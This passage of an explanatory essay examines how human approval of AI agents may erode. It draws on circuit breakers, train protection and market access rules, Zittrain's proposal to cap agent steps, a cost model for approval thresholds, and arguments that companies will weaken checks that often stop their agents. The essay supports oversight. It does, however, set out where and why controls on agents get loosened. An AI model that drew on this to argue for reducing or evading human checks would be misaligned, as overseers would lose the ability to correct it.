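A marketplace's owner could install circuit breakers as an exchange does, but nobody owns the space between marketplaces. For that space, Zittrain proposes borrowing a rule from the internet, where each packet of data carries a counter and routers discard it after a set number of hops so that it can't circulate forever. An agent would likewise stop after a set number of steps until a person restarted it, and would carry a label identifying it as an agent and giving a way to reach whoever is responsible. The refund agent, for example, might get 2,000 steps. The rule would also have to limit agents started by other agents, because each could otherwise begin with a fresh count.

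The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests that armed forces adopt circuit breakers for military AI, as stock markets did after 2010. But enemies have no common marketplace, and Scharre had already pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack such fail-safes.

### Where approval goes first

The precedents suggest that people first give up approving actions that are small, frequent and easy to repair, because checking them costs more than it saves. Suppose a person earning $30 an hour takes two minutes to check a refund, so each check costs $1. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the person catches half of its errors, a check saves on average 0.5% of the refund, so it is worth making only for refunds above $200. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to $2,000. The threshold also rises to $2,000 if the agent's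 error rate stays at 1% but a tired reviewer catches only 5% of the errors, which is about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command after 50 prompts.

By this reasoning, human approval of routine code edits should be among the first to disappear, and the usage figures show that this has already begun. The Cipher Brief predicts that approval will end in cyber defence before it ends in lethal attacks, because a compromised network is easier to accept than a destroyed building. Tasks such as legal work may be different, because both checks and mistakes are expensive and no program can yet take over the checking.

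Human approval should be kept longest for rare decisions with large or permanent effects. Software shuts down reactors, cuts power to parts of the grid and isolates laptops from the network, but people still decide when to restart or reconnect them. For AI agents, the equivalent decisions would be letting a blocked agent resume, deleting records, making large payments and approving the plan before work starts. Claude Code's users already seem to give plans more thought than permission prompts.

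Laws may keep some human approvals in place after they have stopped being useful. JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, cites the EU AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a Californian proposal to require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. It argues that such laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything. Danielsson finds that promises always to keep a human in the loop are usually not credible where AI saves a lot of money.

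### Pressure on correctable AI

Companies have little reason to remove an agent's off switch, because it doesn't interrupt the agent until somebody uses it. They have more reason to weaken or remove checks that stop the agent often. For example, Spain's railway operator disconnected a train protection system that had caused false stops, and Citigroup tripled a price threshold in a volatile market. In 2012 the Chicago Fed warned that some brokers might loosen their checks to send orders faster, and that others relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, which didn't always stop a wrong order in time.

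An agent that asks too many questions is like a train that brakes for no reason. Its makers can teach it to tell good questions from needless ones, or they can just make it ask less, and customers will find it hard to see which they have done. Even if every agent on the market accepts correction, people might have fewer chances each year to correct them.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) describes how the same thing could happen in a crisis. In its model, AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because a move becomes more attractive to one bank when others make it too. When others are selling, the first to sell gets the best price, so a bank that stops its system to think during a run loses money to those that don't. A pause that seemed sensible when planned therefore becomes hard to order.

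### Rules before or after accidents

Most of the specific rules in the older fields followed accidents. Automatic train control became compulsory after the Chatsworth collision, grid reliability rules after the 2003 blackout and price bands after the Flash Crash. The market access rule is a partial exception because it came before Knight's failure, but it let each firm set its own limits.

AI has partly broken this pattern. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their systems. Both measures predate the attack on Hugging Face. Like the market access rule, they set a general duty and leave most of the detail to the companies.

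If the precedents hold, numerical limits will come after accidents, as the 30% threshold for cancelling trades and Citigroup's basket limit in London did. For AI agents, they might limit the number of steps and the amount spent, and set a minimum wait before any irreversible action.

Zittrain thinks labels should be added now, because technologies like this go from a phase when it is too early to tell what will go wrong to one when it is too late to do much about it. The railways took 12 years after the law passed to fit the brakes, even though they knew where all their trains and tracks were. Zittrain points out that nobody has a list of where AI models are running.
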